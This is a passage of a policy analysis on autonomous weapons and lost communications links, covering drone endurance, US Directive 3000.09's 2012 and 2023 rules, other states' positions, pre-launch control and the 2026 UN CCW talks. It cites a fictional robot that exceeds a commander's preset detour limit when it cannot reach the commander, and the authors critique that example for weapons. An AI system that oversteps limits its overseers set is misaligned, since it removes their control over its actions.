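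The two-thirds rule applies only at the speed that maximizes range. At 2 metres a second, which the vehicle might need to make headway against a current, the hotel load's share of total power falls to a fifth and the range falls to 480 kilometres. The 50-watt computer then shortens the range by only about 3 percent.

### Two large uncrewed submarines

The U.S. Navy's Orca is about 26 metres long with its payload section. Boeing, which builds it, delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023. Orca runs on batteries and recharges them with diesel generators, which need air. According to Boeing's figures for the prototype, Echo Voyager, the batteries last a little over two days at walking pace, or about 280 kilometres. Orca can also raise an antenna when it comes up for air, so people can use these stops to supervise it, although the navy may prefer that it stay silent.

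The Congressional Research Service has reported that the navy wants Orca to lay mines covertly, including the Hammerhead, a planned mine that carries an anti-submarine torpedo. Orca can release such a mine at a place a commander chose before the mission. The mine then waits for a submarine and launches its torpedo without human approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover mines, so its definitions don't establish how much human control this arrangement involves.

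In September 2025 Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks, smaller vehicles made by Anduril, for 1.7 billion Australian dollars. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said they could carry out surveillance and strikes. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described human control as a series of measures, including design, testing, training and orders as well as the attack itself. Australia could apply much of that control before a Ghost Shark dives, and this approach doesn't require an operator to approve each shot. However, the paper doesn't specify what the navy would permit on a particular mission.

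### Navigation and the use of force

The comparison below covers typical practice, with exceptions in each column.

| | Small quadcopter | Armed ground robot | Large underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it can wait | Minutes in the air | Days | Days or weeks |
| Room for a computer | Little | Plenty | Plenty, but its power use reduces range |
| Live video | Until jamming or terrain cuts it | Often, through satellites or relays | None on a long patrol under water |
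| Who navigates | A pilot, with software near the target | A driver, with software on easier routes | Software |
| Who chooses the target | Usually a person | A person, except against some aircraft | Planners beforehand, or a mine's sensor |

Poor communications links explain autonomous navigation best under water, where a vehicle has to steer itself regardless of its battery capacity. Links are often worse on the ground than in the air, but ground robots don't navigate better than aircraft. An army may need software to drive a robot through a forest long before the software can do it. Open water has few obstacles, although a submerged vehicle can't receive GPS and its estimate of its position gradually drifts.

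The use of force doesn't follow the same order. Software on two aerial drones, the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia Molniya, probably selected targets, although an operator could have used a radio, satellite or fibre link. Armed ground robots can detect and aim at soldiers, but their operators still decide whether to fire. Those operators usually have a working link, so their restraint is weak evidence of what Ukraine would do if Starlink failed along the whole front.

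The lack of a communications link can lead to automatic attacks even without an advanced computer, as with some naval mines. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service around 1980, could detect a submerged submarine and release a homing torpedo. Like the Harpy, it searched for a distinctive military signal within an area that people had chosen. Nearly every submerged submarine is a warship, so a simple rule of attacking when that signal was detected was easier to accept than a similar rule for trucks or people on land.

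## What national doctrine requires when the link is lost

In 2012 the United States adopted an explicit rule for armed uncrewed vehicles that lose contact with their operators. It dropped the rule from its policy in 2023, and no other major military power seems to have published anything as specific. Armed forces do plan for lost links as a matter of flight safety. A large remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper flies a preset route until contact returns, but that procedure doesn't cover what the aircraft may attack.

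### Human judgment without approval of every strike

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive in 2012, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this phrase has not changed since then.

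Neither version defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, although some officers have thought it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS called this "simply wrong".

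The policy relies instead on reviews and tests. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

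Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at objects, such as missiles and drones, and not at people.

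Early experiments also fall outside the review, as Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense when the 2023 revision came out. But the directive counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding, so an army could not use this exemption to send an experimental hunting drone to war.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the three reviewing officials requested the waiver together, but now any one of them can request it. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of every weapon.

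Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must pass realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Jamming is probably the most predictable countermeasure against a drone, so a test in which the link always worked would hardly be enough. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected. The 2012 version required them to "ensure" this, and Scharre calls the new wording softer.

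The Pentagon may also find it harder to carry out such tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the department's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials had said that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09, but the finding is a reason to doubt that practice matches the written rules.

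### The 2012 rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) dealt with lost links in a single sentence. It required semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed vehicles, or built into them, to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage a target or specific target group that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A later copy on the department's website updates a reference but keeps this sentence unchanged.

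Under the rule, a weapon that lost its link could still strike the target its operator had chosen, but it could not pick another. If that target had left, the drone would have to return, land or crash. The United States accepted that jamming would make it miss some opportunities to strike.

The word "degraded" extended the rule to a drone that had lost its video link but could still receive commands.

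A weapon that broke this rule fell outside the standard approval process, but the Pentagon could still develop and field it if the senior officials approved both steps. The rule did not apply to weapons that the directive already classed as autonomous, which needed senior approval anyway unless they were defensive or non-lethal.

### How the 2023 text treats a lost link

The 2012 sentence does not appear in the 2023 directive. Scharre comments on many changes between the two versions but not this one. A Department of Defense article about the release quotes an official who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

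The drafters may have thought another change made the sentence unnecessary. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone programmed to choose a new target after losing contact has such a mode, so it needs senior review, as it did in 2012.

However, the new test depends on what the designers intend, while the old rule was about what the weapon does. If a jammed drone is following a marked truck and its tracker jumps to a similar truck nearby, the drone could still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to select a target. The 2012 directive arguably gave engineers a specific duty to prevent such a jump. The 2023 directive treats the jump as a failure and requires engineers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting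 the mission's objectives. Its glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, but the directive has no separate rule for them.

A more general rule can also apply when the link is lost. A weapon must complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other factors that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version of the rule limited only time. A drone without a link can't get further input unless it flies back into contact, so in practice it would usually have to end the attack.

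Losing the link does not by itself trigger this rule, so a drone may carry on without contact as long as it stays within its limits. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and area, but the directive sets no specific limit in minutes or kilometres. The example quadcopter would run out of energy in less than 19 minutes regardless. For an underwater vehicle that can travel for nine days, the limit would depend almost entirely on what the commander set.

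The 2023 revision also made some defensive weapons more dependent on a link. In 2012 an operator-supervised weapon was exempt from senior review only if it was defending a site or vehicle with people present. As Scharre explains, those people could physically switch it off if it malfunctioned. The new exemptions also cover weapons that are far from their operators and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, so supervising these weapons depends on communications.

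By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement even if the weapon suffers a failure. Since jamming can cause a failure, a strict reading would require the weapon to cease fire when its link goes down. But the directive doesn't explicitly require this, and a commander whose uncrewed ship is under attack from drones and jammers might well reject that reading.

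### Three cases

The table applies both versions to an American weapon that attacks with lethal force. It leaves out the defensive exemptions and the waiver.

| What the weapon does | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a target that an operator marked before the link failed | No senior review | No senior review, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Chooses a new target after the link fails | Breaks the standard design rule, so it needs senior review | Has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review |
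| Searches for its own targets from the start | Senior review | Senior review |

Following a marked target is the easiest case, because the directive lists terminal guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. *Just Security* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. Early versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, but operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive.

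Even here, the limit on area could matter. In the earlier example, the drone took 90 seconds to catch a truck driving away at 50 kilometres an hour, and the truck travelled 1.25 kilometres in that time. If the operator meant to hit the truck within 500 metres of where it was marked, the truck would leave that area after 36 seconds. The drone should then break off, but without a link it will do so only if someone has programmed the limit into it.

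The two cases are harder to tell apart when an operator has selected a group of vehicles that then scatters. Without a link, software has to decide whether a single tank still counts as part of the group, a question the drones could otherwise refer to the operator. *Just Security* warns that if such a strike broke the laws of war, it would be unclear how to hold responsible the commander who approved the original target.

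The directive also covers weapons that can choose new targets but normally don't. Ukraine's First Azov Corps has Hornet drones that can reportedly attack without an operator, but its policy reserves the decision for a person. Such a policy would not exempt an American unit from senior review, because the directive requires review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. American commanders also need approval to modify a weapon to work autonomously. These rules bind only the Pentagon, so they don't govern how Ukraine uses its Hornets, even though an American company makes them.

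In the third case, the link does not affect the classification. An American version of the Harpy would need senior review under either text, and the reviewers would have to consider how long and over what area it could search. After they approved it, the directive would not require it to stay in contact with anyone.

*Just Security* writes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the American military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It found no reports of any in use, but no direct statement from the Pentagon that there are none. Under the directive, senior officials could still approve such a weapon.

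Under American policy, therefore, losing its link during a mission doesn't entitle a weapon to choose a new target. Anyone who thinks jamming makes this necessary has to persuade senior officials before the weapon is fielded, or obtain a waiver.

### An overdue revision

The 2023 text may not last much longer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 2012 version had an expiry date, but that was an administrative deadline for renewal, unrelated to progress in AI.

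By early December there was still no public report of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public. For now, nobody outside the government can tell whether any revision restores the rule on lost links.

The memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to ensure that their AI systems are controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact, so on a literal reading such a drone is uncontrollable until it reconnects.

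The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. An enemy might do this by jamming a drone's link, and a company might do it by switching off its satellite service. A weapon that needs no link would avoid both problems. People who want more supervision and people who want less could therefore both cite the memorandum.

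A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment, and lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops. An ally might respond to such an attack by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which Gallego warned could give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

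The letter contained six questions, on subjects such as friendly fire, civilian harm and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. None was specifically about lost links, but an enemy who can jam a weapon's link can also prevent its operator from correcting an error, so the danger of manipulation is greatest when a weapon is out of contact.

### The Senate draft and the new command

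On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would write much of the existing policy into law, including the senior review. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In some ways the draft is stricter than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers enough data to monitor them and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

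The Arms Control Association's account doesn't mention a separate rule for lost links, and it is hard to see how a weapon could meet these requirements without a link. If a weapon must allow supervision throughout its mission, the law would rule out a Harpy-like weapon that searches beyond radio range. If it only needs equipment that allows supervision while the link works, jamming could still leave it unsupervised. The committee's support for autonomous weapons makes the second reading more likely. A fail-safe that made the weapon abort on losing contact could narrow the difference between the two readings, but "manual control" is impossible when no command can reach the weapon.

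Hegseth is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to get uncrewed weapons into service faster. He announced it on 30 September, with a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to let soldiers, engineers and companies adapt equipment together in quick cycles. Each of the armed services will also set up its own component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

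The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. It wants Congress to give the command new legal powers, but Hegseth could delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't act, according to a memo obtained by Vincent.

The command's emphasis on speed could conflict with the 2023 directive, which requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Both sides in Ukraine constantly change their jamming and software. A command that tried to keep up might have to seek frequent reviews, ask for waivers or press for looser rules. It could also avoid most of these reviews by keeping its weapons semi-autonomous.

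### Britain, NATO and Ukraine

American allies have mostly published broad principles. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. If the link fails, supervision ends but the preset limits still apply. The policy has no rule for which targets the weapon may then attack.

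NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles contain almost the same requirement. Neither set specifies how to deactivate a weapon that can't receive an order. A designer could have the weapon shut itself down when it detects a problem, but software that has mistaken a civilian car for a military one won't detect one.

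Ukraine has far more experience of lost links than any of these countries, but it relies on the general principle that a human makes every decision to strike. The First Azov Corps' version of that principle appears to allow exceptions. With the Hornet, the corps may already have a capability that the 2012 American rule would have barred from semi-autonomous weapons. What a drone does after losing its link therefore depends on its settings and the unit's orders, which outsiders cannot inspect.

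### Russia and China

Russia and China have published much less about how their forces may use such weapons, and their clearest statements are in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In its papers, Russia accepts that humans should keep control and that it should be possible to deactivate an autonomous weapon. But it leaves the form of control to each state and allows a higher-level control system to intervene instead of a human operator.

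Russia's practice doesn't fit even this loose standard well. Investigators found no link to an operator on the V2Us of late 2025 or the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, so nobody could have deactivated them in flight, and a rule about lost communications would hardly have applied to them.

A Chinese paper from 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. An unacceptable one combines several features, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately.

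A weapon that has lost its link may not fit either of China's categories. It is not clearly acceptable, because its operator can't suspend it, but it may attack too narrow a class of military targets to be clearly unacceptable. Taken literally, the requirement that operators be able to suspend a weapon "at any time" is stricter than anything in the American directive, because it would rule out flying out of contact with the operator. But it is a diplomatic position, and there is little public evidence of what orders Chinese units have for a weapon that stops responding.

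The comparison below covers published positions, which may differ from classified orders.

| Country or body | Position on human control | Rule for a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Appropriate human judgment | No new targets for semi-autonomous weapons, unless senior officials approve |
| United States, 2023 | Appropriate human judgment | No specific rule, but limits on time and area |
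| United Kingdom, 2022 | Involvement that suits the context | None |
| NATO, 2021 | Ability to disengage or deactivate | None |
| Ukraine | A human decides on each strike | None known |
| Russia | Ability to deactivate, in a form each state chooses | None known |
| China, 2022 | Ability to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | None stated |

The lack of detailed rules elsewhere could also affect American policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some American military leaders believe the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. They worry about falling behind a rival, which could happen even if American forces had perfect communications.

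## Whether human control can be exercised before launch

A crew that expects to lose contact with a weapon can still set limits before launch on the type of target, the area, and the duration, and can fix the conditions for aborting. British policy accepts such limits as a form of human involvement. Critics object that a person who doesn't know what the weapon has found and can't stop it isn't in control of the attack. Both sides agree that people make important decisions before launch but disagree about how long those decisions remain sound.

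### Deciding early with less information

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), the Dutch researchers van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control gives people more time to think, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation in which the machine will act. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute changes, which a weapon without a communications link can't receive.

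The researchers give three naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. When people lay a mine that explodes on recognising the sound of a certain type of ship, they have not decided which ship it will hit. An uncrewed vessel ordered to attack whatever it classifies as a threat has even more freedom. The researchers see no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and leave it to experts to judge each case.

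In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, traces the legal and ethical problems to the target profile. This is the general description that a weapon compares with its sensor data. A person who launches a weapon with such a profile "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

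A weapon can apply some advance limits much more reliably than others.

| Limit set before launch | What the weapon has to measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time | The situation changes before the time is up |
| Area | Its own position | Civilians enter the area, or the weapon misjudges where it is |
| Type of target | A shape or a signal | It mistakes a civilian object for a military one |
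| Abort if civilians are near | Who the people nearby are | It misses them or takes them for soldiers |

Any weapon can carry a clock and so enforce a time limit set before launch. A rule against attacking when civilians are present would protect them most directly, but it is the hardest limit for a weapon to apply, because recognising civilians takes the kind of judgement that small onboard computers handle worst.

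The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants both kinds of control. In 2021 it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

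The second proposal is partly about how quickly a target's status can change. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus is carrying soldiers when a commander approves it as a target, but it has returned to civilian use and is no longer a lawful target by the time the weapon strikes. A tank, by contrast, will almost certainly still be a military object an hour later. People's status can change fastest, since a soldier can surrender in seconds, and the ICRC struggles to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

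Even when the target is a tank, a commander can't judge everything before launch. The tank may later stop beside a hospital, and although it would still be a military target, the commander's estimate of civilian harm would be out of date.

### Orders written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for any autonomous weapon that will operate out of contact. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander's directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. It would also specify what the weapon must record for later review.

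The commander would do most of the work before signing the plan, rehearsing missions in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation would slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones, such as underwater vehicles, until a person could follow their decisions. The plan would also have to cover inaction. One of Devitt's examples is an autonomous vessel that comes across a stranded boat but would reveal its position by helping.

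Devitt acknowledges that research has often failed to link advance care directives to better outcomes, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can foresee the choices that will arise. Devitt warns that planners should expect similar problems in war, but hopes they can limit a machine to a few functions that they can plan for. A machine also can't revise the agreement, which makes it more likely to follow orders, including an order that its commander would by now have withdrawn.

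The comparison with a patient's directive is also weak because a doctor or relative can see the patient and interpret the document, whereas software has to interpret the instructions for a weapon that is out of contact. In addition, patients make choices about their own bodies, but a weapon's instructions affect people near the target, who have not agreed to them.

Devitt argues only that a justified weapon should have a directive that sets out the justification, and doesn't endorse any particular weapon. The demand is sensible even for people who doubt the larger idea, because a written directive would at least show what the commander knew and expected.

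Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for something looser. They start from mission command, in which commanders explain an operation's purpose and limits, then let subordinates work out how to achieve it. They would treat a machine in a similar way, shaping its decisions through constraints and preferences without trying to predict each action.

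Their main illustration is a fictional ground robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The robot's message doesn't reach the commander, so the robot takes the detour, and the commander approves it partway through. The researchers treat this as the sort of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

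That seems right for an ambulance. But the robot exceeded its limit when nobody could answer, and that is when an advance limit on a weapon matters most. If an attack drone left its permitted area because the mission seemed important, the commander's later disapproval could not undo the strike. Advance limits on weapons therefore have to be stricter than those in the ambulance story, and the weapon has to abort when it reaches them.

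### Thirty seconds and ten minutes

Endurance determines how much an advance limit has to cover. A weapon that flies at speed v for a time t after losing contact can be anywhere within a distance vt of its last supervised position, if nothing restricts its route. The area of that circle is:

A = π(vt)²

At 20 metres a second, the weapon can travel 600 metres in 30 seconds, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.1 square kilometres. In 10 minutes it can travel 12 kilometres, and the circle grows to about 452 square kilometres, which is larger than the city of Kharkiv. A 20-fold increase in time therefore increases the area 400-fold.

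The next table adds two measures of what a commander would need to know. One is the area from which a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour could enter the circle in that time. The other is how long a surveillance drone would take to scan the circle once, if it flew at the same speed and filmed a strip about 580 metres wide.

| Time without contact | Greatest distance | Area within reach | Area from which a car could arrive | Time to scan the area within reach |
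|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 m | 1.1 km² | 3.2 km² | Under 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2.4 km | 18 km² | 52 km² | 26 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 12 km | 452 km² | 1,300 km² | 11 hours |

Suppose the order is to attack any truck within reach. Before a 30-second gap, the crew can look over nearly the whole area and see whether a civilian truck is there. Before a 10-minute gap, the area is so large that the first pictures would be 11 hours old by the time the scan finished, and even 40 surveillance drones would need about 16 minutes to cover it. If there were one civilian truck for every 4 square kilometres, the area within reach would contain an average of 0.3 civilian trucks for the 30-second gap and 113 for the 10-minute gap. A commander who gave the same order before the longer gap would know almost nothing about most of the trucks it covered.

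Ten minutes is a realistic figure, because the example quadcopter has about that much flight time left when it reaches a target area 10 kilometres away.

A commander can shrink the search area by setting a boundary. A weapon confined to one square kilometre can search for 10 minutes without coming near most of those 113 trucks. But a car could still drive in from more than 8 kilometres away during that time, so the commander's information about the square can go out of date. The weapon also needs an accurate position to stay inside the boundary. Without satellite signals, the small sensor error in the earlier inertial example grows to 180 metres in 10 minutes. If that error could be in any direction, a drone whose navigation system placed it inside the square could be anywhere in an area of about 1.8 square kilometres.

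Ten minutes can be acceptable where little civilian activity resembles the target. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, suggests that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in well-ordered airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm the enemy's position. The information was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

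Ramos uses the story to argue for human judgement, but it also shows that a person with plenty of current information can make a terrible mistake. A radio call alerted the platoon to the error at once. When a weapon is out of contact, the commander may learn of an error only after the mission, if at all.

### Distinction and precaution

The laws of war already require some decisions before an attack and others during it. The principle of distinction limits attacks to military targets. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

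A target profile makes verification harder. The commander can verify that military trucks are lawful targets, but only the software examines the particular truck. The commander also has to estimate civilian harm for every place where the weapon might find a truck, whether on an empty road or outside a school. This may be possible within a 1-square-kilometre boundary, but across 452 square kilometres it would usually be guesswork.

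The duty to cancel an attack can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, it applies only when someone learns that something is wrong, and an operator without a link to the weapon learns nothing. On the broader reading, an army shouldn't plan its attacks so that nobody can find out. The narrow reading has some support in practice, because the law doesn't prohibit artillery shells, which no one can recall. But a shell goes where its crew aimed it, so the same reasoning applies much less clearly to a weapon that searches for a target for 10 minutes.

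The word "feasible" makes the choice of weapon part of the legal question, because it generally means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A unit that sends a drone that will lose contact may have failed to take a feasible precaution if it has fibre-optic drones in its store. If it has nothing else to send, it may not have failed, so the legality of using the same drone on the same mission could depend on what else the unit has.

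### Who answers for a mistake

If a drone stays within its time and area limits but destroys a school bus that its software classified as a military truck, the state that launched it may owe compensation, because states are responsible for what their armed forces do. Convicting a person is harder, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge and the commander expected the drone to hit military trucks. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but that rule doesn't cover the drone's mistake because software can't commit a crime.

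Some states see a legal gap because the law places obligations on states and individuals but none on machines. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons, describes this concern in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Hepworth and colleagues think the gap is not real, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch. They would hold people to account through the military unit as a whole. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN talks that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. Both positions are partly right. Somebody programmed, approved and launched the drone in the example, but if each person made a small and reasonable-looking decision, a court may find nobody guilty.

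Devitt holds that moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions. A commander who received misleading or partial information about the weapon would not be fully responsible for what it did. A signed directive could help investigators trace such failures to a manufacturer or a senior officer. It could also make the person who signed it a scapegoat. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that this can happen when a system gives people responsibility without the time or information to exercise it.

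### Autonomy or defeat

The necessity argument holds that jamming leaves an army with only two options: let its weapons choose targets, or lose.

An officer on a heavily jammed front could make a strong case for exercising human control before launch. The enemy decides where to jam, and can also hunt relay aircraft and shell the crews who operate fibre-optic drones. Those drones can fly only as far as their cables reach. A company or foreign government can restrict a satellite service, as Ukraine discovered in October 2026. Hepworth and colleagues add that control through a continuous, high-capacity link is brittle because an intelligent opponent will try to break it. If a lost link always ended the attack, one good jammer could protect everything around it.

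Holding fire also leads to deaths. A rocket launcher that escapes will fire again, perhaps at a city. The army might shell the wood where the launcher is hiding, and a drone that searched for it could do less harm than a hundred shells. An enemy that accepts no such restraint would strike whenever it could.

Jamming seldom cuts every link at once, as the spread of fibre-optic drones shows. Where no link survives, an army can still attack a bridge or warehouse that a person chose beforehand, or a vehicle that a pilot marked before losing contact. It can also restrict the weapon to a narrow class of military targets, as Harpy crews do by limiting it to radars.

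The comparison with shelling is the strongest part of the case. Sending a drone to search one wood for a few minutes might well be a more careful choice than shelling it, provided the army could lawfully have shelled the wood. But the comparison supports only a short search within a small area, not a search for launchers across 452 square kilometres, because no lawful artillery barrage would cover that much ground.

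An army can also decide not to strike. Commanders already call off attacks because of fog, lack of ammunition or doubt about a target, and the law sometimes requires them to. Military necessity does not excuse breaking the rules. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected that defence in 1948, reasoning that the rules already take military needs into account.

After these replies, the argument still applies only to moving targets that nobody has marked, in places that neither cable nor satellite reaches. An army that insists on a human decision will miss some of them, and people may die as a result. But that insistence would lead to defeat only if the missed targets decide the war, and the public evidence from Ukraine doesn't establish that they do.

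### What the UN draft requires

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of experts drafted elements for a possible new instrument. *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a paper from states that wanted to begin negotiations, describes a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

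The central phrase in the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft also allows the use of autonomous weapons only in line with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that human control might be a new obligation.

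In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The difference matters here because a commander can finish exercising judgement and care before launch, whereas "control" more naturally implies some continuing influence over what the weapon does.

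The two sides also argued about predictability, which is necessary for setting limits in advance. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected in January that the chair had deleted a requirement for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The ICRC's account suggests that a similar requirement was back by July. The July draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and it didn't ban targeting people.

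On 4 September, the last day of the talks, the chair said the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone that can choose targets would therefore seem to qualify even if its unit always asks an operator to approve them. The chair also distinguished, much as the Pentagon does, between a specific group of targets that people have picked out and a category within which the system chooses.

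Türkiye then stated for the record that it understood the paragraph on human control to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. It said the text should not require constant direct control. Türkiye could therefore accept the phrase and still hold that a person may exercise control before launch. The group adopted its report by consensus that evening.

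### The November conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged them to agree on binding rules, including a ban on weapons that target people (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday all its operative parts were in dispute. The "protocol" later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". In the early hours of Saturday, Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The parties finally agreed to "elaborate,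 by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist reports that the expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

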